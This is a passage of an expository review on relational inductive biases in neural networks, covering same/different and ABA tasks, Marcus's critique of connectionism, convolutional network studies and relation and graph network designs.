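# Relational inductive biases in neural networks and out-of-distribution generalisation on abstract relations

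## Abstract relations, built-in assumptions and tests on unfamiliar inputs

An abstract relation, such as "same" or the pattern ABA, does not depend on the particular objects it relates. People learn such relations from a few examples and apply them to unfamiliar objects. Neural networks trained on a limited set of objects often solve problems involving those objects but fail when the same relation appears among new ones. One proposed remedy is a relational inductive bias, an assumption about objects and their interactions that the designer builds into the network before training.

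Suppose a learner trains on rows of three pictures, where cat, dog, cat follows the pattern ABA and cat, dog, dog does not. It is then given the row plane, car, plane. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) use this example in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* to show that the learner must carry over only the fact that the outer two items match and the middle one differs from them. It must ignore everything else, including what a cat looks like. But the training rows also fit a simpler rule, "a cat in third place means ABA", which is useless for planes.

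Researchers have responded in three ways. Some build networks that apply one learned function to every pair of objects. Others use a relational bottleneck, which passes only the relations between objects, not the objects' own features, to the network's reasoning component. A third group keeps the network general and relies on varied training data.

### Entities, relations and biases

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) supplied much of the vocabulary. An entity is anything with attributes, such as a stone with its size and mass. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than" or "same size as". Relations can depend on the surroundings. For example, a stone falls with greater acceleration than a feather in air but not in a vacuum. A rule is a function from entities and relations to other entities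 and relations. For example, "Is X heavier than Y?" takes two entities and returns one value. Recognising the pattern ABA takes at least two comparisons (first item with third, first with second) and another rule that combines the answers.

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits equally well. For example, linear regression allows only straight lines, however the points lie. A bias can also come from a penalty on large weights, a Bayesian prior, or the architecture of a network. Biases usually reduce the number of examples a learner needs but make it less flexible, and a bias that does not suit the problem makes results worse.

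A relational inductive bias is an inductive bias that constrains how a network handles entities and their interactions. Battaglia and colleagues concede that this is not a precise, formal definition. Nearly every network has some relational bias under such a loose definition, so it is more useful to ask which bias a network has and how strong it is.

### What ordinary layers already assume

Battaglia and colleagues compare four common types of neural network layer by what each treats as an entity, which entities it lets interact, and which function it reuses.

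| Layer | Entities | Relations assumed | What the layer reuses | Changes that do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Single units | All to all | Nothing | None |
| Convolutional | Grid elements, such as pixels | Between neighbours | One small set of weights at every position | Shifts in space |
| Recurrent | Time steps | Each step with the one before | One update function at every step | Shifts in time |
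| Graph network | Nodes | Whatever edges the input contains | One function for all edges, another for all nodes | Reordering of nodes and edges |

In a fully connected layer, every output unit has its own weight for every input. If such a layer receives three pictures side by side, what it learns about cats in the first position does not transfer to cats in the third. A convolutional layer avoids this by applying the same weights across the image, which suits photographs, where nearby pixels vary together and the statistics are much the same everywhere. It suits the relation "same" less obviously, because the two matching objects may be in opposite corners. A recurrent layer combines each new input with a running summary of what came before. A graph network takes its connections from the input, where an edge between two nodes means that they interact.

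A collection of objects has no natural order. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of a solar system, whose centre of mass does not depend on the order in which the planets are listed. But a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, may learn the right answer for one order and fail on another. Three planets can be listed in 6 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Computing each planet's features with one shared function and then averaging them removes the dependence on order.

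To predict where each planet will be next, a network must account for the pull between every pair of planets. It can apply one function to each pair and add up the results. If the moons of different planets barely affect each other, the designer can drop those pairs, which leaves a graph. Other layer types are closely related to this design. The computation resembles a convolution if the designer keeps only the pairs that are close in space, and a fully connected layer if a single function takes in all the objects at once.

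Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) point out in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* that a graph network normally receives its relations as edges, but in a problem like ABA the network has to find the relations itself. The usual workaround is to connect every object to every other. The number of edges then grows with the square of the number of objects, so nine pictures need 72 directed edges.

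### Embeddings, inner products and attention

Before a network can compare two pictures, its encoder has to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers called the picture's embedding. In *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, for example, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) reduce each greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to 128 numbers. They apply the same encoder to every image, so identical images get identical vectors.

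One way to compare two embeddings is to join them end to end and pass the result through an MLP. Each unit of the MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With enough units, an MLP can represent practically any relation. Altabaa and Lafferty object that nothing in the design forces the MLP to compare the embeddings. For example, it might respond whenever the first embedding represents a cat and ignore the second.

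The inner product forces a comparison between two vectors. It multiplies their matching components and adds up the products, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. Among vectors of equal length, the score is highest when the two are identical, so it serves as a measure of similarity. It is also symmetric, meaning that swapping the vectors does not change the score. This suits "same" but not relations such as "brighter than", where the order of the objects matters. For those relations, the designer gives each side of the comparison its own learned transformation.

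The scores for all pairs in one problem form a relation matrix. Suppose that embeddings have length one and that different objects have perpendicular vectors, whose inner product is zero. The matrix for cat, dog, cat then has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and plane, car, plane gives the same matrix. Real encoders rarely meet these conditions exactly. A cat and a dog may well score higher than a plane and a car, and then the two matrices agree only roughly.

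Attention, the central operation of the transformer, uses inner products to decide how information moves. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, gives a compact account. Three learned linear maps turn each item's vector into a query, a key and a value. The inner product of item i's query with item j's key is a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which makes them positive weights that add up to one. Item i's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

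wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

new vector for item i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose the third item in the sequence cat, dog, cat has scores of 2, 0 and 2 with the three positions. The weights are then about 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, so the new vector comes almost entirely from the two cat positions. A transformer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own maps. It joins their outputs, adds the item's old vector, and passes each item separately through an MLP.

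Joshi shows that these steps are the update of a graph network in which every item has an edge to every other. So the transformer, which many people treat as the general-purpose alternative to relational designs, also has a relational bias. Unlike a relational bottleneck, it passes on values computed from the objects' own features and uses the inner products only to weight them. Kerg and colleagues (2022) note in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* that transformers use such scores to route information and do not base the prediction on them directly.

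### Four ways a test can differ from training

Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that out-of-distribution generalisation is not a single problem, and that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in distribution. A claim that a model generalises out of distribution therefore means little unless it specifies how the test data differ from the training data.

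The standard categories of distribution shift do little to distinguish the tests below, so finer ones are needed. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same. All the tests below fit that description, since the rule that makes plane, car, plane an ABA row is the same in training and testing.

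Every test problem contains held-out objects, which never appear in training. Webb, Sinha and Cohen established this design with 100 images, each a different Unicode character. They withhold m of the images, train on problems made from the rest, and test on problems made only from the withheld ones, with m set to 0, 50, 85 or 95. For the same/different task they also use m = 98, which leaves two characters and only four training problems. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) still uses the setting with 95 withheld objects, along with harder settings that have only two or four objects in training.

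A test can instead contain unseen relations or unseen combinations of familiar parts. Three items can match or differ in five ways, which *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) lists as AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. Kerg and colleagues train on triplets of the forms AAA, ABA and BAA (equivalent to ABB) and test on the other two. To test new combinations, one design in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) trains on some pairings of two transformations and tests on the rest.

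A third kind of test uses larger sizes or values than those in training, such as rows of five after training on rows of three, or magnitudes beyond any in the training set. The same work on equivariant operators calls this extrapolation, as opposed to interpolation within the range already covered. Some designs cannot process larger inputs. For example, an MLP with one weight for each of the nine entries in a three-object relation matrix has too few weights for the 25 entries of a five-object matrix. A graph network can process both because its functions act on one edge or one node at a time, but its answers on the larger input may still be wrong.

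Finally, a test can keep the relation and its size fixed while changing the objects' appearance or adding a misleading feature. Kerg and colleagues give each object a background colour that is irrelevant to the answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) uses a harder test with text tokens. Each problem shows one complete ABA or ABB example and the first two tokens of a new row, and the network must predict the third. In the most biased version, half the vocabulary appears only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network can identify the pattern from the example's last token without comparing tokens. The roles swap at test time, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

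Many published tests apply several of these changes at once. The triplet test of Kerg and colleagues, for example, uses both new objects and new relations. When a network fails a combined test, the score alone does not show which change caused the failure. It is therefore better to test the changes separately first, as *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) does with misleading correlations and unseen attribute values.

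### The standard tasks

Four small tasks recur in this literature, mostly in the versions that Webb, Sinha and Cohen built. In same/different, the network receives two images and reports whether they match. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs from 100 images, 9,900 are "different", so a network could score 99% by always answering "different". The designers therefore duplicate "same" problems until the two answers are equally common, which brings chance performance to 50%.

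Relational match-to-sample requires a network to compare relations. The network receives a source pair and two target pairs, and must pick the target whose relation matches the source's. The task comes from research on animal cognition. When the task uses large arrays of objects, an animal can succeed by responding to how varied the display looks. Using pairs removes that cue. Altabaa and Lafferty use a version with triplets, and *Matching Object or Relation?* offers a choice between a candidate that shares the source's relation and one that matches its objects.

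Distribution-of-three derives from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. The first row shows three objects. The second shows two of the same three, in any order, and the network must pick the missing one from four choices, which are the three objects plus an extra one. Random guessing scores 25%. A network that only rules out the objects already visible in the second row has two choices left and scores 50%, so a score near 50% does not show that the network has learned the full rule.

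The identity rules task is the ABA problem. The first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network again picks from four choices to complete the second row with the same pattern. The task goes back to a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, in which seven-month-old infants distinguished sequences like "ga ni ga" from sequences like "ga ni ni" when the syllables were new. Li and Webb's text version has no list of choices, but guessing between the two tokens in the unfinished row is right half the time.

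*An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a separate family of tasks, the Relational Games. Each image shows objects on a three-by-three grid, and in most of the games the network labels it true or false. The training objects are pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, which *pix2rule* (2021) shows drawn within a three-by-three block of pixels. Eight pentominoes fit in such a block, and with rotations and reflections they make 37 shapes, which come in 25 colours. One held-out set consists of hexominoes (six joined squares) and the other of striped squares, and neither shares a shape or a colour with the training set.

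In the table below, letters in the Relational Games rows stand for pentominoes, which people name after the letters they resemble.

| Task | Example | Correct answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | Cat, cat | Same | 50% |
| Relational match-to-sample | Source: cat, cat. Targets: plane, plane or plane, car | Plane, plane | 50% |
| Distribution-of-three | Cat, dog, plane; then plane, cat, ? | Dog | 25% |
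| Identity rules | Cat, dog, cat; then plane, car, ? | Plane | 25% |
| Games: same | Two red Ts, same orientation | True | 50% |
| Games: between | T, V, T in a straight line | True | 50% |
| Games: occurs | T in the top row; V, T, V in the bottom row | True | 50% |
| Games: xoccurs (as "occurs", but the other two bottom objects must differ) | T in the top row; V, T, X in the bottom row | True | 50% |
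| Games: row matching | T, V, T in the top row; X, W, X in the bottom row | True | 50% |
| Games: left-of | Darker T to the left of a lighter V | True | 50% |
| Games: colour/shape | Red T and red V | Same colour, different shape | 25% |

Shanahan and colleagues make half the examples in these games true and half false. They also include near misses, such as two objects of the same colour but different shape, as often as pairs that differ in both respects, so that judging by colour alone does not solve the task.

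Scores on the games are not always comparable between papers. Shanahan and colleagues feed in the whole picture, so their networks must also work out where the objects are. Kerg and colleagues present the grid piece by piece as a sequence, so their networks don't have to locate the objects.

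## Why a network can fit the training examples and miss the relation

A network can answer every training problem correctly without having learned the relation, because many other rules usually fit the same problems. Training corrects the network's answers on the objects in those problems but does not directly constrain its answers on other objects.

### Two objects, four pairs and many rules

In the hardest setting of the same/different task, only two of the 100 characters, here called P and Q, remain for training. The whole training set is then four pairs, with P,P and Q,Q labelled "same" and P,Q and Q,P labelled "different".

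A true test of equality fits all four examples, but so does a lookup table with four entries, which a small network can implement. The network has one input unit for each character in each position, set to 1 when that character is there and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit adds the input for P in first position to the input for Q in second position, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. Its value is 1 for the pair P,Q and 0 for the other three. A second hidden unit does the same for Q,P. The network outputs "different" if either hidden unit is active and "same" if neither is.

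This network makes no training errors. But new characters R and S activate neither hidden unit, so it outputs "same" for every new pair. That output is correct for R,R and wrong for R,S, so the network scores 50% on a balanced test. A network built to detect P,P and Q,Q instead would output "different" for every new pair and also score 50%.

The 100 characters make 10,000 ordered pairs, and the training set fixes the answer for four of them. That leaves 2^9,996 ways to label the full set that fit the training data, only one of which is equality. Training on 50 characters fixes 2,500 pairs and leaves 7,500 open. Training on more characters rules out more of the wrong labellings, but the data never determine the answers for pairs of held-out characters. Something other than the data, an inductive bias, has to favour equality.

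The psychologist Gary Marcus makes the same point with numbers. Suppose that 2, 4, 6 and 8 each map to themselves. Most people would say that 7 also maps to itself, but the rule "leave even numbers alone and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the examples just as well and gives 6. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) concludes that every learner prefers some rules over others that fit the examples equally well, and that a network is a plausible model of human thought only if its preferences match ours.

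### Weights that never change

Marcus argued against eliminative connectionism, the position that networks of simple units can explain thought without anything that works like a symbol or a variable. He accepted that such networks could represent a relation like identity, but claimed that their learning rule prevented them from learning it from realistic data.

Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes the weight on a connection by this amount:

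change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

When the sending unit's activation is zero, the product is zero, so the weight doesn't change. If each object has its own input unit and no training problem contains a plane, the plane unit stays at zero throughout training, and every weight leading out of it keeps its random initial value. Everything the network learned from cats and dogs is in other weights. Marcus likens the plane unit to one added after training.

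The output side has a similar problem if the network must name an object, as when it completes "plane, car, ?". For an output unit of the kind Marcus considers, the error signal is

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The formula does not include the other output units, so success with "cat" does not help the unit for "plane". Training even pushes that unit's output towards zero, because "plane" is never the right answer in the training examples and so its target is always zero.

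Marcus tested this on the identity function, where the output should copy the input. His network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and each input was a string of ten binary digits. The network learned the function when trained on all 1,024 strings. He then trained it only on strings ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary. When the test string ended in 1, the network copied the other digits and put 0 in the last place. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. The answer was not unreasonable, since the last digit of the output had been 0 in every training example.

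Marcus found the same failure in a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. After training on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not complete "a blicket is a ...". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted no word strongly. Marcus argues that more examples of the same kind would not help, because a network trained on 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

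Training on the same strings in another task did not help either. Marcus first trained the ten-digit network on identity with all the strings, so that every unit had taken part in learning. He then trained it to reverse strings, using only even numbers, and it still failed to reverse the odd ones.

These networks could generalise in a more limited way. When "Mary" and "Susan" had appeared in matching sentences, a network predicted both after "John blickets", even though "blickets" was a new word. When Marcus trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, its prediction of "Mary" gradually weakened. The network had assigned a new context to familiar categories, but a relation like identity requires a different output for each new input.

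### What distributed embeddings alter

Giving each object its own unit is an extreme choice. An image encoder represents each picture with many numbers (128 in Webb, Sinha and Cohen), so a plane activates many of the same units as a cat. Because training on cats has changed the weights from those units, the zero-gradient argument no longer strictly applies, and what the network learned about cats affects its answers about planes.

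A weaker version of the argument holds if the encoder is fixed and training uses plain gradient descent. Each update to the weights for one input position is then an error signal times a training embedding, so the total change is a weighted sum of training embeddings. If a new object's embedding has a component perpendicular to all of them, these weights act on that component exactly as they did at random initialisation. In a 128-dimensional embedding space, two training objects span at most 2 dimensions, and fifty span at most 50. In Marcus's case, each object has its own input unit, so a new object's embedding is perpendicular to every training embedding. Later theorems on unseen symbols address the problem for whole networks.

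Even complete overlap would not settle which rule the network learns. Let the embedding be a single number, 0 for P and 1 for Q, and consider two formulas for "different":

(x − y)² and x + y − 2xy

Both formulas give 0 for P,P and Q,Q, and 1 for P,Q and Q,P. When a new object at 0.5 is paired with itself, the first formula gives 0, which is correct, but the second gives 0.5, halfway between the two answers. The new object lies between two familiar ones and uses an input that was used in training, yet the result depends entirely on which formula the network learned.

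Marcus gave two replies to the appeal to distributed representations. First, realistic new items often have new features. For example, a model of a balance beam trained with up to n weights on a peg has no experience with n + 1. Second, a distributed output cannot always show several answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. "Arthur and Victoria" then activates all four units, and so does "Penny and Mike". The second reply matters for a network that lists a mother's children, but not for one that only has to answer "same" or "different".

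Marcus also acknowledged that his argument does not apply to some designs. A single copying unit that moves along the string uses the same weight for every digit, so it copies a final 1 correctly even if every training string ended in 0. He regarded this as symbol manipulation built out of network parts, so he did not think it supported the eliminative position. That objection matters little to an engineer who only wants the network to generalise. The first of the three remedies is based on reusing one function in many places.

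### Infants and new syllables

Marcus's argument assumed that people generalise to entirely new items. In 1999 he and three colleagues tested this with seven-month-old infants, who are too young to have been taught a rule. In the first experiment, 16 infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard sentences made only of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker during each sentence, and the experimenters measured how long the infant looked at it.

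The infants looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 showed this preference. Two further experiments addressed simpler explanations:

| Experiment | What it controlled for | Unfamiliar pattern | Familiar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA against ABB | New syllables | 9.0 s | 6.3 s | 15 of 16 |
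| ABA against ABB | Sequences of speech features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants | 7.35 s | 5.6 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB against ABB | Presence of a doubled syllable, which both patterns contain | 8.5 s | 6.4 s | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". In their simulations, a simple recurrent network failed to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, for the reason Marcus had given the year before.

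Two advocates of neural networks replied within months. They agreed that a network generalises only where new items share active units with old ones, but pointed out that this overlap can arise in internal representations the network learns, as well as in the raw sound. For example, if hearing encodes the loudness of each syllable relative to its neighbours, sentences at different volumes can have similar representations. Perception may also register whether a syllable repeats the one before it. An AAB sentence then becomes "same, different" and an ABB sentence "different, same", which ordinary statistical learning can tell apart. Marcus answered that the need for overlap was the weakness, since many tasks involve new items that have no overlap with old ones.

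The critics were right that looking times cannot show whether infants learned a rule or statistics computed over a signal for "same". But on their account, infants must either be born with that signal or have learned it earlier, and a network trained from scratch on a handful of objects has neither an innate signal nor earlier learning. The well-known infant result is also less secure because a later replication across several laboratories did not reproduce the effect.

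### Convolutional networks and the 23 problems

Image recognition gave the dispute a new test in the 2010s. Convolutional networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories, but they had trouble recognising that two squiggles matched. Matthew Ricci, one of the researchers who studied the problem, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness is about the simplest question one can ask about an image without depending on the image's features. The main experiments, from 2018 and 2022, show what networks can learn in place of the relation.

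Most of them start from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems from 2011. Each image shows simple closed curves in black on white, and the network must decide whether the image obeys a hidden rule. In problem 1, two shapes must be identical apart from their position. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes must lie between the other two.

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine networks on each problem, with two, four or six convolutional layers and three filter sizes, and kept the best result. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018), the fuller journal version, reports that they used a million training images and a million test images per problem.

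The networks learned many of the spatial problems, such as "next to" or "touching", and the best and worst networks differed by less than 10% in final accuracy. The networks did consistently worse on problems about sameness, and on problems 7 and 20 even the best network was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In problem 20, one shape must be the mirror image of the other across the line midway between them. People in the original 2011 study learned problem 20 from about six examples on average.

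The split could have come from the pictures, because each SVRT problem has its own kind of image. Ricci and colleagues therefore built a controlled version that uses the same images for both tasks. Each image contains small square patterns of random black and white cells. In the spatial task, the network classifies whether the patterns lie side by side or one above the other, and in the same-different task, whether any two are identical. They varied the size and number of the patterns and the size of the image. For each setting, they trained a new network on 20 million images and repeated this ten times.

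The networks learned the spatial task almost at once in every run and approached 100%. The same-different task was harder, and how much harder depended on the setting:

- **Larger images:** once the image was more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs never rose above chance. Networks that did learn reached lower final accuracy as images grew.
- **More patterns:** final accuracy also fell as the number of patterns rose from two to six.
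- **Larger patterns:** no visible effect between 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 cells.

The last result is the most informative because it suggests that the networks did not memorise individual patterns. There are 512 possible 3 by 3 patterns and more than 500 trillion 7 by 7 patterns, so a network that relied on memorisation should have failed on the larger ones. The number of possible positions also matters. A 4 by 4 pattern has 729 in an image 30 pixels wide and 31,329 in one 180 pixels wide. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another to detect a match between them. Each template works for any pattern but only for one arrangement, so larger images require many more templates.

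This is a better strategy than a lookup table, but it is not a general test of sameness. The evidence for it is indirect, because the experiment had no held-out objects and measured only how readily a network fitted a stream of fresh images. Wider and deeper networks showed the same trend. They were more accurate when they learned, but they failed to learn in more runs. The difficulty disappeared when Kim and colleagues separated the two patterns by hand and gave each to its own copy of the network.

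### The same relation in different drawings

The 2018 networks were small, and this affected their results. Two 2021 papers, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (Messina, Amato and colleagues), reported success with much deeper networks, including ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry signals past some of their layers. On problem 1, such networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the older and shallower AlexNet stays at chance, according to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*. A review by Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, gives accuracies above 95% on four same-different problems, including problem 20, after training on 400,000 images.

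But the test images in these studies came from the same generator as the training images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) changed the drawing style but kept the relation. They took ResNets pretrained on photographs or sketches and trained them on 28,000 images from problem 1. They then tested the networks on new images from that problem and on nine redrawn versions, with 5,600 images of each kind.

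Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random "same" image a higher score than a random "different" one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. It does not depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold between the two answers, so a network cannot fail merely because a new drawing style shifts all its scores. The 50-layer network that did best overall had these results:

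| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| New images from problem 1 | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker lines, scrambled shapes | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random colours, filled shapes, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

The network did better on drawings that were closer to the training images. Networks of 18 to 152 layers showed much the same pattern, and so did a relation network, although it did better than they did on several of the redrawn sets.

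To test whether the training images were too uniform, Puebla and Bowers trained on all the versions except one and tested on the one left out. This helped, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines and only just reached 0.7 on the arrows. In another experiment, the networks also learned to report whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, using images from every version. They did this almost perfectly, yet the ResNets still failed to judge sameness among the bent lines and arrows. So the ResNets could process the unfamiliar drawings well enough to locate the objects, but their ability to compare objects did not carry over.

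In their broadest test, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on all ten versions and tested them on four new ones. The AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles and no higher than 0.7 for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares differed from the bent lines seen in training only by an added horizontal stroke. The networks' usual mistake was to call different objects the same. In several of the hardest sets, the two different objects have the same parts arranged differently, such as a large circle above a small one and a small one above a large one. A network that compared lists of parts would make this mistake, though Puebla and Bowers did not test that explanation directly.

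They also repeated the experiment with the two objects in separate images, each processed by its own copy of the same network. Kim and colleagues had found that this made the task easy to learn, but networks trained only on irregular polygons still did poorly on scrambled shapes and bent lines. Training on all the earlier versions raised the AUC on connected squares from at most 0.7 to at least 0.8, but generalisation to the new sets remained imperfect. A follow-up, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023), tested a ResNet and five newer designs on 14 sets of images, and none did well on all of them.

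Later networks have done better. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Gupta, Rane and colleagues optimised the starting weights of a six-layer network across many small tasks, and it reached about 95% on seven of ten withheld drawing styles. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) found that pretrained vision transformers also generalised.

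## First view: apply one learned function to every pair of objects

Marcus's copying unit handled a digit it had never copied because it used the same weight at every position in the string. The first of the three proposed remedies extends this idea to pairs of objects. The designer builds the network to apply the same two-input function to every pair in the problem, and training determines what that function computes.

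### Familiar parts in new combinations

Battaglia and colleagues argue that AI research should make combinatorial generalisation a top priority. By this they mean drawing new inferences from familiar building blocks. For example, a person can plan a first flight to San Diego and a meal at an Indian restaurant there by combining routines they already know.

Older approaches to AI, such as logic and grammars, built in a lot of structure, partly because data and computing were expensive. Deep learning mostly dropped that structure and relied on large amounts of data. Battaglia and colleagues want to combine built-in structure with learning from data. In their designs, a graph specifies which things interact, and the network learns how they interact.

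For instance, a function learned on pairs of planets still gives the right forces in a solar system that was not in the training data, if that system's pairs resemble the training pairs. The argument does not cover problems made of held-out objects, because they contain no familiar pairs.

### The relation network

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, put this idea into a small module that can follow almost any encoder. It is called a relation network, and its formula is short:

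output = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

Here oᵢ is the vector for object i. The function g is an MLP that takes the vectors of two objects and returns another vector. The network adds up these results for all pairs, and a second MLP, f, turns the total into an answer. Training adjusts f, g and the encoder together.

The sum covers every ordered pair, including each object with itself, so n objects make n² pairs. The row cat, dog, cat has nine. Suppose g returns 1 when two pictures match and 0 when they differ. Each picture matches itself, which adds 3, and the two cats match each other in both orders, which adds 2, so the sum is 5. It would be 9 for three cats and 3 for three different animals.

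But cat, cat, dog also gives 5. It contains the same pictures as cat, dog, cat, and a sum over all pairs is the same whatever their order. No choice of f or g can therefore tell the pattern ABA from AAB in this case. The designer has to add each picture's position to its vector. Then g can return three numbers, one for a match between positions 1 and 2, one for 1 and 3, and one for 2 and 3. If g counts each pair once, the totals are:

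- **cat, dog, cat:** (0, 1, 0)
- **cat, cat, dog:** (1, 0, 0)
- **cat, dog, dog:** (0, 0, 1)

Now f only has to recognise (0, 1, 0) as ABA. The row "plane, car, plane" gives the same total if g really compares the pictures.

Santoro and colleagues contrast the relation network with an MLP that receives all n objects at once. To detect a relation between any two of them, the MLP would have to learn the same function n² times, once for each pairing, whereas the relation network learns it once and runs it n² times. Sharing the function across pairs also yields more training examples from the same data. Battaglia and colleagues point out that a single scene of four balls, all connected by springs, provides twelve examples of how one ball acts on another.

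Relations among more than two objects require many more evaluations. Stabinger and colleagues note that, with n objects, the number of evaluations for relations among r of them grows roughly as n to the power r. For example, 64 objects form 2,016 different pairs but 41,664 different triples.

### The graph network block

A relation network gives one output for the whole set of objects, but predicting where each of several balls will move requires an output for every ball. Battaglia and colleagues' graph network can produce an output for each object, and also lets the designer leave out pairs that do not interact.

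Their running example is a set of rubber balls joined by springs in a gravitational field. Each ball is a node with a vector that holds its position, velocity and mass. Each spring provides directed edges, which run from a sender to a receiver and carry the spring constant. A global value represents the gravitational field.

One graph network block has three update functions, which are usually small neural networks:

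new edge = φᵉ(edge, receiver, sender, global value)

new node = φᵛ(combined incoming edges, node, global value)

new global value = φᵘ(combined edges, combined nodes, global value)

The block also has three aggregation functions. One combines the edges that arrive at each node, another combines all the edges, and the last combines all the nodes. Each must accept any number of inputs and give the same result regardless of their order, as a sum, mean or maximum does.

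Suppose that balls A, B and C lie in a row from left to right, with a stretched spring between A and B and another between B and C. The springs pull with forces of 2 and 3, and a pull to the right counts as positive. The block then works through six steps:

| Step | Computation | Result for the balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update every edge | Forces of +2 on A, −2 and +3 on B, and −3 on C |
| 2 | Combine the edges that arrive at each node | +2 for A, +1 for B, −3 for C |
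| 3 | Update every node | A new velocity and position for each ball |
| 4 | Combine all the edges | The forces add up to 0, as Newton's third law requires |
| 5 | Combine all the nodes | The total kinetic energy |
| 6 | Update the global value | The net force and total energy of the system |

Training usually corrects only the final predictions, so a trained block may compute something other than these physical quantities.

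The output is again a graph, so designers can run several blocks in a row. After one block, A's state depends on B but not on C, unless the global value carries that information. After two blocks, A's state can also depend on C. Problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph need many of these steps.

### Relation networks and attention as special cases

A relation network is a graph network block with parts removed. Every object has an edge to every object, and the edge function g takes only the two nodes as input. The block skips the node update, sums the outputs of g over all edges (step 4), and applies f to that sum as the global update (step 6).

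Self-attention keeps the node update and drops the global value. Its edge function produces a score for each pair and the sender's value vector, and step 2 computes the weighted sum of the value vectors. In a relation network, comparing two objects can do more than set a weight, because g can combine them in any way and its whole output enters the sum.

In *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025) define a relational inductive bias more strictly than Battaglia and colleagues did, as an assumed graph over the entities in an input. They prove which graph underlies each common type of attention. In ordinary self-attention, the graph connects everything to everything, as in Joshi's account. In masked attention, which transformers use to generate text, each item receives information only from itself and earlier items. In the sequence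 cat, dog, cat, the last position can draw on all three pictures and the first only on itself.

The mask replaces a forbidden score with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. A designer can remove any edge this way, so a transformer can use the same graph as a more specialised network. The practical difference is often whether the designer specifies the connections or the network learns how much weight to give each one.

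### What sharing guarantees

Whatever the training data, the design uses the same g for every pair, can process any number of objects, and produces an output that does not depend on their order.

A relation network may still give wrong answers about larger sets. It adds up nine terms for three objects and a hundred for ten, so f, which computes the answer from the sum, may receive totals far outside its training range.

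Sharing g removes the dependence on position, but g can still respond to particular objects instead of comparing them. With only the characters P and Q in training, g can act as the lookup table described earlier, returning 1 for P with Q in either order and 0 for every other pair. If f outputs "different" whenever the total is above zero, the network gets all four training pairs right but labels every pair of new characters "same".

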